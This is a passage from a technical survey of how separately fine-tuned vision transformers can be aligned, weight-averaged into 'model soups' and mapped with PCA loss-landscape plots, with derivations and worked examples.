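The remaining barriers could have several causes. The search may have missed the right ordering, and there are so many orderings that, as Ainsworth and colleagues point out, a failed search can hardly ever disprove the conjecture. Averaging also weakens the signal inside a network. Take two matched units whose outputs have the same variance σ² and correlation ρ. The variance of their mean is

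$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\sigma^2$$

With a correlation of 0.4, only 70% of the variance remains, and in a deep network this loss can build up from layer to layer. *REPAIR* (2022) calls this variance collapse and counters it by rescaling the averaged network's internal signals. This simple correction can undo the part of a barrier that comes from the loss of scale.

The networks may instead have learned different things. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) found a notable barrier between convolutional networks even after reordering, and concluded that training with large learning rates reaches diverse solutions. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect, although ordinary training would probably not find them. Whether reordering works therefore depends on both the network's design and the solutions that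 training reaches.

### Aligning vision transformers

Theus and colleagues trained small vision transformers from separate random starts. Reordering units was not enough to align one network with the other, so the researchers used three steps, none of which changes what the network computes.

The first step reorders the hidden units of each feed-forward part, as in weight matching.

The second step pairs up the attention heads. Two heads can have different query and key matrices and still compute the same attention, because an invertible change to one matrix can cancel an opposite change to the other. Theus and colleagues therefore compare products that such changes don't affect: the query matrix times the key matrix, which determines where a head attends, and the value matrix times the output matrix, which determines what it passes on. They pair the heads to minimize the total difference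 between these products.

The third step concerns the residual stream, the running vector for each patch to which every layer adds its result. Transformers normalize this vector before each layer uses it. One common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its overall size, which a rotation doesn't change. The whole stream can therefore be rotated if the matrices that write to it apply the rotation and those that read from it undo it. Many vision transformers use another method, LayerNorm, but Theus and colleagues rewrite it as RMSNorm by moving its other operations into the neighbouring matrices. To find the best rotation (or reflection) O, they collect the weights that touch the stream in each network, R_A and R_B, and solve

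$$\min_{O^{\top}O=I}\ \lVert R_A-R_B\,O\rVert^2$$

This problem has an exact solution. The best pairing of units and the rotation depend on each other, so the procedure is repeated, and the barrier stops falling after about five rounds.

Their strongest method, learned matching, starts from this result. It mixes the two networks in proportions between 40:60 and 60:40, measures the mixture's loss on training images, and adjusts the reorderings and the rotation to lower that loss. The table gives the loss barriers on test images.

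| Alignment | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 |
| Pairing units by their responses to images | 1.27 | 2.11 |
| Weight matching, with rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Learned matching, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Learned matching, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Weight matching, which uses no images, removed 79% of the barrier on CIFAR-10 and 72% on CIFAR-100. Learned matching then removed the rest by making small corrections to the rotation, leaving the pairings of units and heads almost unchanged. When Theus and colleagues tried to learn the alignment from scratch, without weight matching, a barrier remained after 15 epochs.

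The alignment leaves both networks' functions unchanged, so the zero in the last row does not come from retraining either one. But learned matching uses training data to minimize nearly the same quantity that the test then measures. A rotation of a 256-dimensional stream also has 32,640 adjustable numbers, in a network with roughly three million weights. The result shows that one network has an equivalent copy that mixes perfectly with the other. It is weaker evidence that the two had learned the same features.

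Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, look more closely at what happens inside each head. They object that Theus and colleagues use products to pair the heads but ignore the symmetry of the matrices that make up those products. A case with single numbers shows why this could matter. A head with a query weight and a key weight of 1 computes the same attention score as a head where both are −1, but averaging the two heads makes both weights zero. After pairing the heads, Tran and colleagues therefore look for the invertible matrix U that best lines up the query matrices Q and the key matrices K:

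$$\min_{U}\ \lVert Q_A-Q_BU^{\top}\rVert^2+\lVert K_A-K_BU^{-1}\rVert^2$$

They do the same for the value and output matrices. Their choice of U depends on how the network records position. Adding a position vector to each patch at the input, as the original vision transformer does, allows any invertible U. Rotary encoding rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, which reduces the number of adjustable values in U from 4,096 to 64 for a head of size 64.

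Tran and colleagues tested their method by replacing part of a trained network with random weights and retraining only that part, several times. In six-layer vision transformers on CIFAR-10, they did this to the first attention layer. The retrained networks were identical everywhere else but still had a loss barrier between them. Matching up their attention heads reduced the barrier to 78% of its original size. Rotating the matrices inside each head into the best alignment reduced it to 10%, and further adjustment reduced it to 9%. So nearly all of the barrier came from differences in how each run had encoded the layer in its weights.

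When Tran and colleagues replaced every layer, they still found low-loss lines between the aligned networks on small datasets, but they found none on ImageNet despite an extensive search over head orders and random seeds. They suggest that with larger datasets and models the loss surface becomes too complex for such lines to exist. However, their algorithm does not rotate the residual stream, which Theus and colleagues needed to do to reach zero. Tran and colleagues also note that nobody has worked out all the symmetries of a complete deep network, and that there is generally no way to certify that an alignment is the best one.

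### Is the barrier only a matter of labelling?

Separately trained vision transformers can differ in labelling, meaning which unit, head or direction in the network does which job. On small image datasets, these differences account for most, and perhaps all, of the loss barrier between the models. If so, a common start could make averaging work simply by giving every model the same labelling.

One way to test this is to fix the units' labels without sharing a start. Some network designs hold a random selection of weights at the same constant values in every run, so that no two units are interchangeable. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst et al., 2026) explains why some of these networks can be averaged without alignment and others cannot. The signals entering a layer usually vary in only a few independent ways. A unit that cannot use one input can often recover the same information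 from others, so most units can still learn most features. But some features then need much larger weights in one unit than in another. Training tends to favour small weights, and if the difference in weight size is large enough, each feature ends up in the same unit in every run. Fixing the labels can then be enough to make separate runs compatible.

Networks can sometimes be averaged even when their units are in different orders. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* averaged separately trained networks without reordering their units. With ResNet-20s 32 times the usual width, the average lost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. After rescaling the output scores, the loss barrier was 0.09, about half of what remained when weight matching had reordered the units first. In such wide networks, each model uses only a few of the available directions, so the two barely interfere and the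 average behaves like an output ensemble. The effect disappears when weaker weight decay lets each model spread over more directions. A low barrier therefore does not prove that two networks have their units in the same order. Fine-tuned vision transformers can be averaged at their normal width, so this effect is unlikely to be why those averages work.

A common start also has a practical advantage over alignment when there are more than two models, because the fine-tuned models all inherit the same neuron ordering from the pretrained network. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) notes that the evidence for reordering mostly concerns pairs. Averaging many models requires one ordering of each network that suits all the others, but an ordering of network B that suits A may not suit C. The paper also reports some evidence that such orderings may be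 possible: in mixtures of three networks, barriers shrink as the networks get wider.

Still, fine-tuned models may inherit more from their common start than a shared ordering of units. The clearest comparison comes from ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. At its usual width, Ainsworth and colleagues could not remove the barrier between separately trained networks by reordering their units. Frankle and colleagues removed it at the same width by having the copies share their first 2,000 steps, 3% of training. The two teams' networks differed in some details, and the search may have missed a better ordering. If no ordering would have removed the barrier, the shared steps determined not only which unit does which job but also which of several different solutions both copies would reach. Pretrained weights may do the same for models fine-tuned from them on ImageNet, where reordering has not removed the barrier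 either.

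## Evidence from vision transformers fine-tuned on one task

For vision transformers, most of the evidence comes from CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, beginning with the model-soup experiments of Wortsman and colleagues.

### A plane through three models

Wortsman and colleagues mapped the loss on a flat slice of parameter space. Their common start, θ₀, was CLIP's ViT-B/32 with a classification head made from the class names. They fine-tuned it twice on ImageNet for ten epochs, which gave θ₁ and θ₂. Three points determine a plane, and two perpendicular directions of length 1 provide its coordinates:

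$$u_1=\frac{\theta_1-\theta_0}{\lVert\theta_1-\theta_0\rVert},\qquad v=(\theta_2-\theta_0)-\big[(\theta_2-\theta_0)\cdot u_1\big]u_1,\qquad u_2=\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Each point θ₀ + xu₁ + yu₂ is a complete image classifier. For a grid of these points, the researchers measured the training loss on ImageNet, the test error on ImageNet, and the mean test error on five "shifted" test sets. The shifted sets use ImageNet's categories but contain different kinds of pictures, such as sketches, artworks, objects in odd positions, and photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them.

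They made two such planes. In one, the two runs differed only in their random seed, which sets the order of the data and the random augmentation. In the other, the second run also used one-tenth the learning rate. In both planes, the contour lines enclosed a single low region, and none of the three models was at that region's lowest point.

The plane contains every weighted average of the three models, so a hill in the middle of the triangle they form would have been visible. The maps also include the training loss, so the basin can be seen directly rather than inferred from accuracy. But they cover only two pairs of fine-tuned models, and each shows only two directions in weight space. When one run used a learning rate ten times larger, the error rose between the two fine-tuned models.

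The low region looks more like a bowl than a flat floor. *Model Stock* (Jang, Yun and Han, 2024) reports an ImageNet accuracy of 63.3% for the same starting model and 78.4% for a model fine-tuned from it in a similar way. This 15-point difference means the starting model cannot belong to a basin under Neyshabur and colleagues' definition, which requires flatness. It could still belong to one under Juneja and colleagues' definition, which requires only that the loss does not bulge upwards.

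### The angle between two runs

A fine-tuned model's task vector is its parameter vector minus the common start, so it records how far and in which direction fine-tuning moved the weights. Wortsman and colleagues compared the angle φ between two task vectors with the gain from averaging the two models, which they defined as

$$\text{Acc}\big(\tfrac12\theta_1+\tfrac12\theta_2\big)-\tfrac12\big[\text{Acc}(\theta_1)+\text{Acc}(\theta_2)\big]$$

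They averaged accuracy over ImageNet and the shifted test sets. The gain tended to increase with the angle. Pairs trained with different settings could reach larger angles than pairs that differed only in random seed.

A bowl-shaped loss would produce this pattern. Suppose both task vectors have length l, and the loss along the line between the models is a parabola with second derivative c. The squared distance between the models is 2l²(1 − cos φ), and the loss at the midpoint lies below the loss at the ends by

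$$\frac{c\,l^2}{4}(1-\cos\varphi)$$

If c and l stay the same, the dip is twice as deep at 90 degrees as at 60. They did not stay the same in the experiment, because changing the learning rate also changes how far a model's weights move. The comparison also left out learning rates of 10⁻⁴ and above, where averaging tends to fail. A wide angle therefore helps only while both models are on the sides of the same basin.

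In a related test, Wortsman and colleagues trained a series of models, increasing one setting, such as the strength of the data augmentation, from each model to the next. They then averaged the two models at the ends of the series. In most cases this average beat every individual model in the series, including those trained with intermediate settings.

### Averaging the 72 models

The main experiment used the 72 CLIP models with random training settings. Learning rates ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and runs lasted from four to sixteen epochs. Averaging all 72 is the simplest option, but a few bad models can spoil the result. Wortsman and colleagues therefore proposed a greedy algorithm:

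1. Set aside some labelled images for choosing models. They used 2% of the ImageNet training set, about 26,000 images.
2. Rank the fine-tuned models by their accuracy on these held-out images, and start the soup with the best one.
3. Take the next model in the ranking and average its weights with those of all the models already in the soup.
4. Keep the new model if the held-out accuracy is at least as high as before. Otherwise discard it.
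5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every model has had its turn.

The averaged model cannot do worse than the best single model on the held-out images, though it could do worse on new ones. In this experiment, the algorithm kept five of the 72 models.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Mean accuracy on shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Second-best single model | 79.89% | 43.87% |
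| Average of all 72 | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy average | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Greedy average, models in random order | 80.79% | 51.30% |
| Output ensemble | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Greedy output ensemble | 81.90% | 49.44% |

The greedy average beat the best single model by 0.65 points on ImageNet and by 2.92 points on the shifted sets. The greedy output ensemble beat the same model by 1.52 points on ImageNet, so the greedy average achieved a little over two-fifths of the ensemble's gain and requires running only one model.

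Averaging the weights of all 72 models produced a model with 79.97% ImageNet accuracy, 0.41 points below the best individual model but above the other 71. It also beat the mean accuracy of the 72 models, which is at most 79.90% because the second-best model scored 79.89%. The shortfall from the best model is compatible with one sloping basin, since an average that includes weak models need not beat the best one even in a convex basin.

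It is also compatible with a few models being separated from the rest by a barrier of high loss. Wortsman and colleagues found error barriers mainly at high learning rates, and the highest learning rates in their random search were in that range. They found that averaging all the models in a sweep beat the best single model only when every model was accurate, as with 12 fine-tuned copies of ALIGN, an image-text model with a convolutional image encoder.

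The algorithm's choices don't show which models share a basin. When it tries a fifth model, it tests a single point, one-fifth of the way from the current average to the new model. A drop in accuracy there could come from either a ridge or a smooth slope towards a weaker model. The test would also miss a ridge farther along the line. Any of the 67 rejected models may therefore share a basin with models the algorithm kept, and there may be barriers between the five it kept.

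### Larger models and other pretraining data

Wortsman and colleagues also applied the algorithm to ViT-G/14, a much larger vision transformer that Google had pretrained on JFT-3B, its own collection of about three billion images. They fine-tuned it 58 times on ImageNet, and the algorithm kept 14 of the models. Averaging the weights of those 14 produced a model with 90.94% accuracy, a record in 2022, just above the previous 90.88%. The single model with the best held-out accuracy scored 90.72%. The highest test score of any single model was 90.78%, even though choosing a model by its test score gives it an unfair advantage.

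The gain of 0.22 points amounts to about 110 more correct classifications among the 50,000 test images, but it was statistically significant. On the shifted test sets, the averaged model scored 85.02% and the single model 84.38%. The 14 models had used different learning rates, loss functions and augmentation, and some had started with different classification heads. Averaging therefore worked even though the models did not all start from exactly the same weights.

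Some of the 58 runs used sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favours weights whose neighbours also have low loss. Adding models trained with one version of this method to the soup sharply reduced held-out accuracy, so the algorithm left them out. A sharp drop after adding a small share of a new model suggests a ridge of high loss between the soup and that model more strongly than a slight decline would, although nobody reported the loss along the line connecting them.

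The greedy average still beat the best single model for a ViT-B/32 pretrained on ImageNet-22k (a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories, also called ImageNet-21k), but by less than with CLIP. In a separate test, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, changing only the random seed. Output ensembles of the ImageNet-22k models also gained less than those of the CLIP models. Output ensembles combine predictions rather than weights, so a loss barrier between models cannot hurt them. The ImageNet-22k models may therefore have gained less from weight averaging because they had less useful variation to average, rather than because a barrier separated them.

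### Fifty models on a thin shell

The 72 models' positions in parameter space are hard to interpret because the models differed in their training settings. Jang and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning CLIP's ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the seed. Within each layer, the 50 models' task vectors had nearly the same length, and every pair formed nearly the same angle.

Those two facts determine the arrangement of the models. Take the common start as the origin, so that each model's parameter vector wᵢ is its task vector. Call the common length l and the common angle θ:

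$$w_i\cdot w_i=l^2,\qquad w_i\cdot w_j=l^2\cos\theta\quad(i\ne j)$$

Let μ be the centre, the mean of a very large number of such models. Averaging the products above gives wᵢ · μ = μ · μ = l² cos θ. Let eᵢ = wᵢ − μ be a model's offset from the centre. It follows that

$$\lVert e_i\rVert^2=l^2(1-\cos\theta)=r^2,\qquad e_i\cdot e_j=0$$

Every model is therefore at the same distance r from the centre, on a thin shell, and any two offsets are at right angles. The average of N models has the offset (e₁ + … + e_N)/N. When its length is squared, all the products between different offsets are zero, which leaves N terms of r²:

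$$\Big\lVert\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e_i\Big\rVert^2=\frac{1}{N^2}\cdot N r^2=\frac{r^2}{N}$$

The average of N models lies r/√N from the centre, where r is each model's own distance from it. For N = 4, the squared distance is 4r²/16 = r²/4, so the average is r/2 from the centre. Averaging sixteen models halves the distance again, to r/4.

Jang and colleagues could not train an unlimited number of models, so they used the mean of their 50 as the centre. Any average of N of those 50 also forms part of that mean, which brings the two slightly closer together. The expected distance becomes

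$$r\sqrt{\frac1N-\frac1{50}}$$

Single models were 13.133 from the mean of the 50, which makes r about 13.27. The table compares the formula with their measurements.

| Models averaged | Distance, formula | Distance, measured | ImageNet accuracy | Shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.13 (used to find r) | 13.133 | 79.72% | 46.37% |
| 2 | 9.19 | 9.192 | 80.24% | 47.76% |
| 3 | 7.43 | 7.439 | 80.35% | 48.18% |
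| 5 | 5.63 | 5.633 | 80.47% | 48.53% |
| 50 | 0 | about 0 | 80.59% | 48.85% |

The formula gives 6.36 for four models. *Model Stock* lists 5.63 for an average of four models in one place and for an average of five in another, but only five fits the geometry.

Accuracy improves steadily towards the centre of the shell, which supports the existence of a basin. The shell alone is not evidence of one. Independent random offsets of similar size are nearly perpendicular in such a high-dimensional space, so networks trained from separate random weights should also form a shell, even though averaging them usually fails.

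These measurements also give a rough idea of the basin's shape. Moving from a single model to the centre gains 0.87 points on ImageNet. If the basin were a perfectly rounded bowl, the share of that gain still missing would shrink with the square of the distance to the centre, to 49% for an average of two models, 32% for three and 18% for five. The measured values are 40%, 28% and 14%, so the surface is close to a shallow bowl, with the fine-tuned models some way up its sides.

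All of these averages are mixtures of fine-tuned models, so they test only the region between those models. Jang and colleagues also tested networks made by adding random noise to the weights at the centre, with the noise scaled in each layer to match the spread of the fine-tuned models. At a given distance from the centre, these noisy networks were about as accurate as the fine-tuned and averaged ones. This is some of the best evidence for a region of low error, because it covers many random directions. It also suggests that, for ImageNet accuracy, a run's offset from the centre acts much like random noise, which averaging cancels.

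The angle experiment suggests a different explanation, that averaging benefits from variety in the training settings. Jang and colleagues tested this by choosing pairs of settings from a greedy soup and training 20 models with each setting. Mixing one model from each group raised ImageNet accuracy, but there was no gain from mixing the two groups' averages, in which the differences between seeds had already cancelled out. The experiment was small, but it suggests that much of the benefit of a varied soup on ImageNet comes from cancelling noise.

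### Moving back towards the start

With only two models, their plain average is still about 0.7r from the centre. Jang and colleagues get closer by moving it back towards the pretrained weights. With the start at the origin and w̄ as the average of two models, the point tw̄ is closest to the centre when

$$t=\frac{\bar w\cdot\mu}{\lVert\bar w\rVert^2}=\frac{l^2\cos\theta}{l^2(1+\cos\theta)/2}=\frac{2\cos\theta}{1+\cos\theta}$$

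If the angle is 60 degrees, t is ⅔, so the merged weights are two-thirds average and one-third pretrained model. The method, called Model Stock, calculates t separately for each layer without using any images.

For two finished models, this reduced the distance to the centre from 9.19 to 7.62. ImageNet accuracy rose only from 80.2% to 80.3%, but accuracy on the shifted test sets rose from 47.8% to 50.4%. The centre scored 48.85% on those sets, so being close to it cannot explain the whole improvement, but maps of the test error do. On a plane through the start, one fine-tuned model and the centre, the point of lowest error for each shifted set lay on the line from the centre back to the start. For the hardest sets, this point was much nearer the start than the point of lowest ImageNet error. The location of the low region therefore varies with the test images, even when every model has trained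 on the same task.

Model Stock's best-known result, 81.19% on ImageNet from two models, is weaker evidence for a shared basin. The version of the method that produced it merges the two models after every epoch and continues training from the merged weights, so the runs are not independent.

### Starts other than CLIP

A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns from unlabeled images by hiding parts of them and predicting the missing pixels. In *Self-Soupervision*, Fuller, Green and Shelhamer (2026) fine-tuned an MAE-pretrained ViT-B on ImageNet. The best single model reached 79.05% accuracy, the plain average 79.12% and the greedy average 79.34%. On ImageNet-C, which contains artificially corrupted images, they scored 28.74%, 30.91% and 30.88% respectively. As with CLIP, averaging helped a little on ordinary test images and more on difficult ones.

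Fuller and colleagues then tested models with more varied training histories. They took four copies of the MAE model and trained each for five more epochs without labels, using a different self-supervised method for each copy. One copy continued to reconstruct pixels, while the others learned by comparing images or altered versions of them. After fine-tuning all four with labels, the researchers tested 64 mixtures spread evenly over the models' convex hull. On each of eight test sets, the most accurate network was a mixture and the least accurate ones were unmixed models. This is a much broader test than averaging pairs, and none of the mixtures had poor accuracy. However, 64 points are few for a three-dimensional region, and the researchers judged connectivity by accuracy instead of loss.

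Averaging was less reliable in *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (Falk, Meynent and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 240 small vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The models started from ten networks pretrained on ImageNet, seven with labels and three with SimCLR, which teaches a network to match two altered versions of the same image. The average of models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed sometimes beat the best of them, but when the models differed in learning rate, optimizer or type of classification head, the average was nearly always worse than the best model.

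These failures do not show that the starting weights were the cause. Falk and colleagues chose settings to produce variety, including learning rates of 10⁻³ and 3 × 10⁻³, which are 10 and 30 times the highest rate in the random search on CLIP. The optimizers also moved the weights by very different amounts. Among the more accurate models, those trained with AdamW ended at an average distance of 448 from their starting weights, and those trained with plain gradient descent at only 3.2. Averaging one of each produces a network about halfway between a model far from its start and one very close to it, which could easily be worse than the better model even with no ridge in the loss between them. Falk and colleagues did not measure the loss along the lines between models.

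### Barriers measured directly

Apart from the planes that Wortsman and colleagues mapped, the evidence so far for a basin is the accuracy of mixed models. The same is true of two larger comparisons. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) took 20 of the 72 soup models and compared weight averages with output ensembles for all 1,140 groups of three. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) applied Model Stock to 2,409 pairs of CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet. Both tested one merged model per group or pair, without measuring how loss changes between the original models.

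High accuracy in the averaged model rules out a serious failure, but it is weaker evidence about the loss. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging the weights of 20 CLIP models with different seeds improved accuracy but not the reliability of the predicted probabilities, on which the loss depends. Ensembling the models' outputs improved both.

*In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) measured loss and accuracy along the entire line from the original CLIP model to each of nine versions fine-tuned on ImageNet, using ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that fool classifiers. Interpolation produced more accurate networks on some lines and failed on others. Since the low-loss region depends on the test images, a failure on ImageNet-A does not imply a barrier on ImageNet. Each line also joins a fine-tuned model to the original, so these results do not test whether two fine-tuned models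 share a basin. For 3D object detection from camera images, *Sparse Recovery Bird's-Eye View Model Soup for Robust Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports low barriers between fine-tuned models, judged by validation performance along the line.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured training-loss barriers between fine-tuned vision transformers. They fine-tuned two copies of a pretrained model on CIFAR-100 with the same batches and augmentation, so the copies would have stayed identical without interference. At a chosen moment, they slightly changed the weights of one copy. After both copies finished training, they measured the loss at 11 points on the line between their weights. They did this for ViT-Base, ViT-Large and ViT-Huge models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and for a ViT-Base that had also been fine-tuned on ImageNet.

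Larger and earlier changes led to higher barriers. The ViT-Base with the extra ImageNet training had the highest barriers, about ten times those of the ViT-Base without it. A shared starting point therefore does not guarantee equal connectivity across pretrained models, and more pretraining does not always help. Kwok and colleagues also found that the distance between two fine-tuned transformers poorly predicted the barrier between them. Weight matching did not reorder any units, so differences in unit order probably did not cause these barriers.

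Ordinary fine-tuning runs use different batches throughout, so Kwok and colleagues expect the barriers between them to be at least as high as those from a single disturbance. Their results cannot be applied directly to the CLIP soups, because they used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, twice the rate that Wortsman and colleagues found too high for CLIP, though they also used a different dataset and much smaller batches. All four of their starting models had also been trained on labelled images, so the measurements do not cover masked autoencoders or DINO, two widely used methods of pretraining without labels.

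## How principal component analysis maps the loss around many models

A plane can pass through any three models, so Wortsman and colleagues could map a shared starting model and two models fine-tuned from it on one plane. Eight models, or the fifty that Jang and colleagues trained, will almost never all lie on one plane. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the plane that fits the whole set most closely, and researchers then measure the loss across it.

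### The idea of PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarizes points that have many coordinates. Suppose a tailor records the height and arm length of a thousand customers. Tall people usually have long arms, so plotting the two measurements gives a long, narrow cloud of points, and a customer's position along its length is enough to estimate both measurements. PCA finds this long axis, which is called the first principal direction. Each later direction is the one along which the points spread out most, among those at right angles to all the earlier directions.

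Spread here means variance, which is proportional to the sum of the points' squared distances from their mean. By Pythagoras' theorem, a point's squared distance from the mean is its squared distance along a plane through the mean plus its squared distance from that plane. This total is the same for every such plane, so the plane with the most variance also has the smallest total squared distance from the points.

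For neural networks, each point is a trained model and its coordinates are its weights. The loss plays no part in choosing the plane.

### Computing the plane

Let θ₁, …, θ_N be the parameter vectors of N models, each with n weights, and let μ be the mean of these vectors. The offsets xᵢ = θᵢ − μ form the rows of an N × n matrix X. The principal directions are the eigenvectors of XᵀX, which this matrix stretches without turning. Each eigenvector's stretching factor, or eigenvalue λ, measures the variance along that direction.

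For ViT-Base, XᵀX would have 86 million rows and as many columns, far too many to store. But the N × N matrix of inner products between offsets contains everything needed:

$$G=XX^{\top},\qquad G_{ij}=x_i\cdot x_j$$

For eight models it has 64 entries. Suppose a is an eigenvector of G with length 1, so that Ga = λa. Multiplying both sides by Xᵀ gives

$$X^{\top}X\,(X^{\top}a)=\lambda\,(X^{\top}a)$$

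So Xᵀa is an eigenvector of the huge matrix, with the same eigenvalue. Its squared length is aᵀXXᵀa = λ, so the direction d with length 1, and the position of model i along it, are

$$d=\frac{X^{\top}a}{\sqrt\lambda}=\frac{1}{\sqrt\lambda}\sum_i a_i x_i,\qquad x_i\cdot d=\sqrt\lambda\,a_i$$

The share of the variance along d is λ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) uses the same shortcut on weights saved during training, and reports that the shortcut generally takes negligible computation compared with training.

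The map consists of the points

$$\theta(\alpha,\beta)=\mu+\alpha d_1+\beta d_2$$

where d₁ and d₂ are the directions with the two largest eigenvalues. Each pair (α, β) gives a complete network, whose loss on a chosen dataset becomes the height of the map at that point. A grid of 25 × 25 points means testing 625 networks.

The offsets add up to zero, so N models vary in at most N − 1 independent directions. Three models vary in at most two directions, so the PCA plane contains all three models.

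### Three models by hand

Take three models with four weights each: A = (0, 1, 0, 1), B = (4, 5, 4, 5) and C = (5, 0, 5, 0). Their mean is (3, 2, 3, 2), and their offsets are (−3, −1, −3, −1), (1, 3, 1, 3) and (2, −2, 2, −2). The inner products are

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}20&-12&-8\\-12&20&-8\\-8&-8&16\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying G by (−1, 1, 0) gives (−32, 32, 0), so one eigenvalue is 32. Multiplying it by (−1, −1, 2) gives (−24, −24, 48), so another is 24. The third is 0, because each row of G adds up to zero. The directions are therefore

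$$d_1=\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\qquad d_2=\tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1)$$

with 57% and 43% of the variance. On the map, A is at (−4, −2), B at (4, −2) and C at (0, 4). These positions preserve the real distances: A and B are 8 apart both on the map and in the full space. The map point (0, −2) stands for the network (2, 3, 2, 3), the weight average of A and B.

Now suppose the loss is 0.1 + ½(w₁ − w₃)², where w₁ and w₃ are the first and third weights. These two weights are equal in all three models, so they are equal at every point of the plane. The map therefore shows a flat loss of 0.1, although raising w₁ alone by 1 would raise the loss to 0.6.

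A plane that captures nearly all the variance can still give a very wrong loss for some of the models. Adding the models D = (4, 2, 2, 2) and E = (2, 2, 4, 2) to the example leaves the mean, d₁ and d₂ unchanged, and the plane still holds 93% of the variance. D and E lie on opposite sides of the plane, and both project onto the centre of the map. The loss there is 0.1, but the real loss of each model is 2.1.

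### From one training run to a set of models

Researchers first used PCA to follow a single network through training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, credit the idea to Eliana Lorch in 2016. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, combined PCA with contours of the loss. They saved the weights of a nine-layer VGG network after each epoch and subtracted the final weights from each saved copy. They then plotted the training path along the two main directions, which accounted for 40% to 90% of the variation.

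Subtracting the final model guarantees that it lies on the plane, but the percentage then measures spread around that model instead of around the mean. The percentage can be high just because most of the run was far from its endpoint.

Ding, Li and Huang (2023) wanted maps that show which directions lower the loss. In *Better Loss Landscape Visualization for Deep Neural Networks with Trajectory Information*, they subtracted the mean of the saved weights, as in ordinary PCA, and then drew the plane through whichever saved copy they wanted to examine. On planes with random directions, a ResNet-20 appeared to be at the bottom of a valley at every stage they plotted, even before training, whereas on the PCA plane the untrained network was on a slope.

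To map the loss around a set of fine-tuned models, researchers apply principal component analysis to the finished models rather than to copies saved during one training run, and they centre the plane on the models' mean. Lu and colleagues do this for CLIP models fine-tuned on different tasks.

### Random planes, three-model planes and PCA planes

| Plane | What generally lies exactly on it | What the map can miss |
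|---|---|---|
| Random directions through one model | That model | Other trained models, downhill directions and saddles |
| Through three chosen models | All three and every mixture of them | Every other model in the set |
| PCA plane of more than three models | Their mean | The models themselves and the straight lines between them |

A random plane is nearly useless for showing several models at once, because they would all project to almost the same point. According to Li and colleagues, the cosine of the angle between two random directions in n dimensions is typically about √(2/(πn)). For ViT-Base this is 0.00009, so projecting a second model's offset onto a random direction shrinks it by a factor of more than 10,000.

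Random planes also make the loss surface look more bowl-shaped than it is. At any point, let κᵢ be the curvatures along the n principal axes of the surface, and let cᵢ be the components of a direction d along those axes. If d has length 1, the curvature along it is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\kappa_i\,c_i^2$$

For a random direction, each cᵢ² is 1/n on average, so the curvature along that direction is usually close to the mean curvature. If the loss curves upwards along 90% of the axes and equally sharply downwards along the other 10%, nearly every random plane shows a minimum, although the point is a saddle. In an example in *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), only about 0.5% of 10,000 random planes revealed a known saddle. *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (2022) recommends plotting along the axes of strongest upward and downward curvature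 instead.

*Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Li and Zhan, 2024) reports the same bias in trained networks. The random directions tested were all within about a quarter of a degree of perpendicular to the downhill directions, and the loss along them nearly always rose on both sides. By choosing directions deliberately, Li, Li and Zhan plotted saddles and a surface shaped like the bottom of a wine bottle.

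A bowl on a random plane can still be real despite this bias. Li, Xu and colleagues computed the most positive and most negative curvatures at each point of their maps. For DenseNet, a convolutional network, the most negative curvature was less than 1% as large as the most positive over a large area.

A plane through three chosen models avoids the projection problem. It contains every straight line between the models, so readers can see the loss barriers along those lines directly. The choice of origin doesn't change the plane. *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020) puts the origin at one of the models, while *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* puts it at the mean of all three. PCA on the same three models gives the same plane with rotated axes.

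With more than three models, the plane of a PCA map usually does not contain the real line between two models. The line between their markers passes through different networks, so the map does not show the loss along the real line. The map does give the correct loss at its centre, which is the weight average of the whole set.

Maps are also hard to compare because rescaling a network's layers can make the loss around it look flatter or steeper without changing its function. Li, Xu and colleagues correct for this on random planes by scaling each part of a direction to match the size of the corresponding weights. Ding and colleagues point out that doing this on a PCA plane would tilt it away from the models, so they scale each direction by a single number. A basin's apparent width on a PCA map therefore depends partly on how the network's weights are scaled.

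### How much variance two directions can hold

Suppose the N task vectors τ₁, …, τ_N all have length l and are at right angles to one another. Their mean has squared length l²/N, and so does its inner product with each task vector. Subtracting the mean gives offsets with

$$x_i\cdot x_i=l^2\Big(1-\frac1N\Big),\qquad x_i\cdot x_j=-\frac{l^2}{N}\quad(i\ne j)$$

In matrix form, with I the identity matrix and **1** a column of N ones,

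$$G=l^2\Big(I-\frac1N\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}\Big)$$

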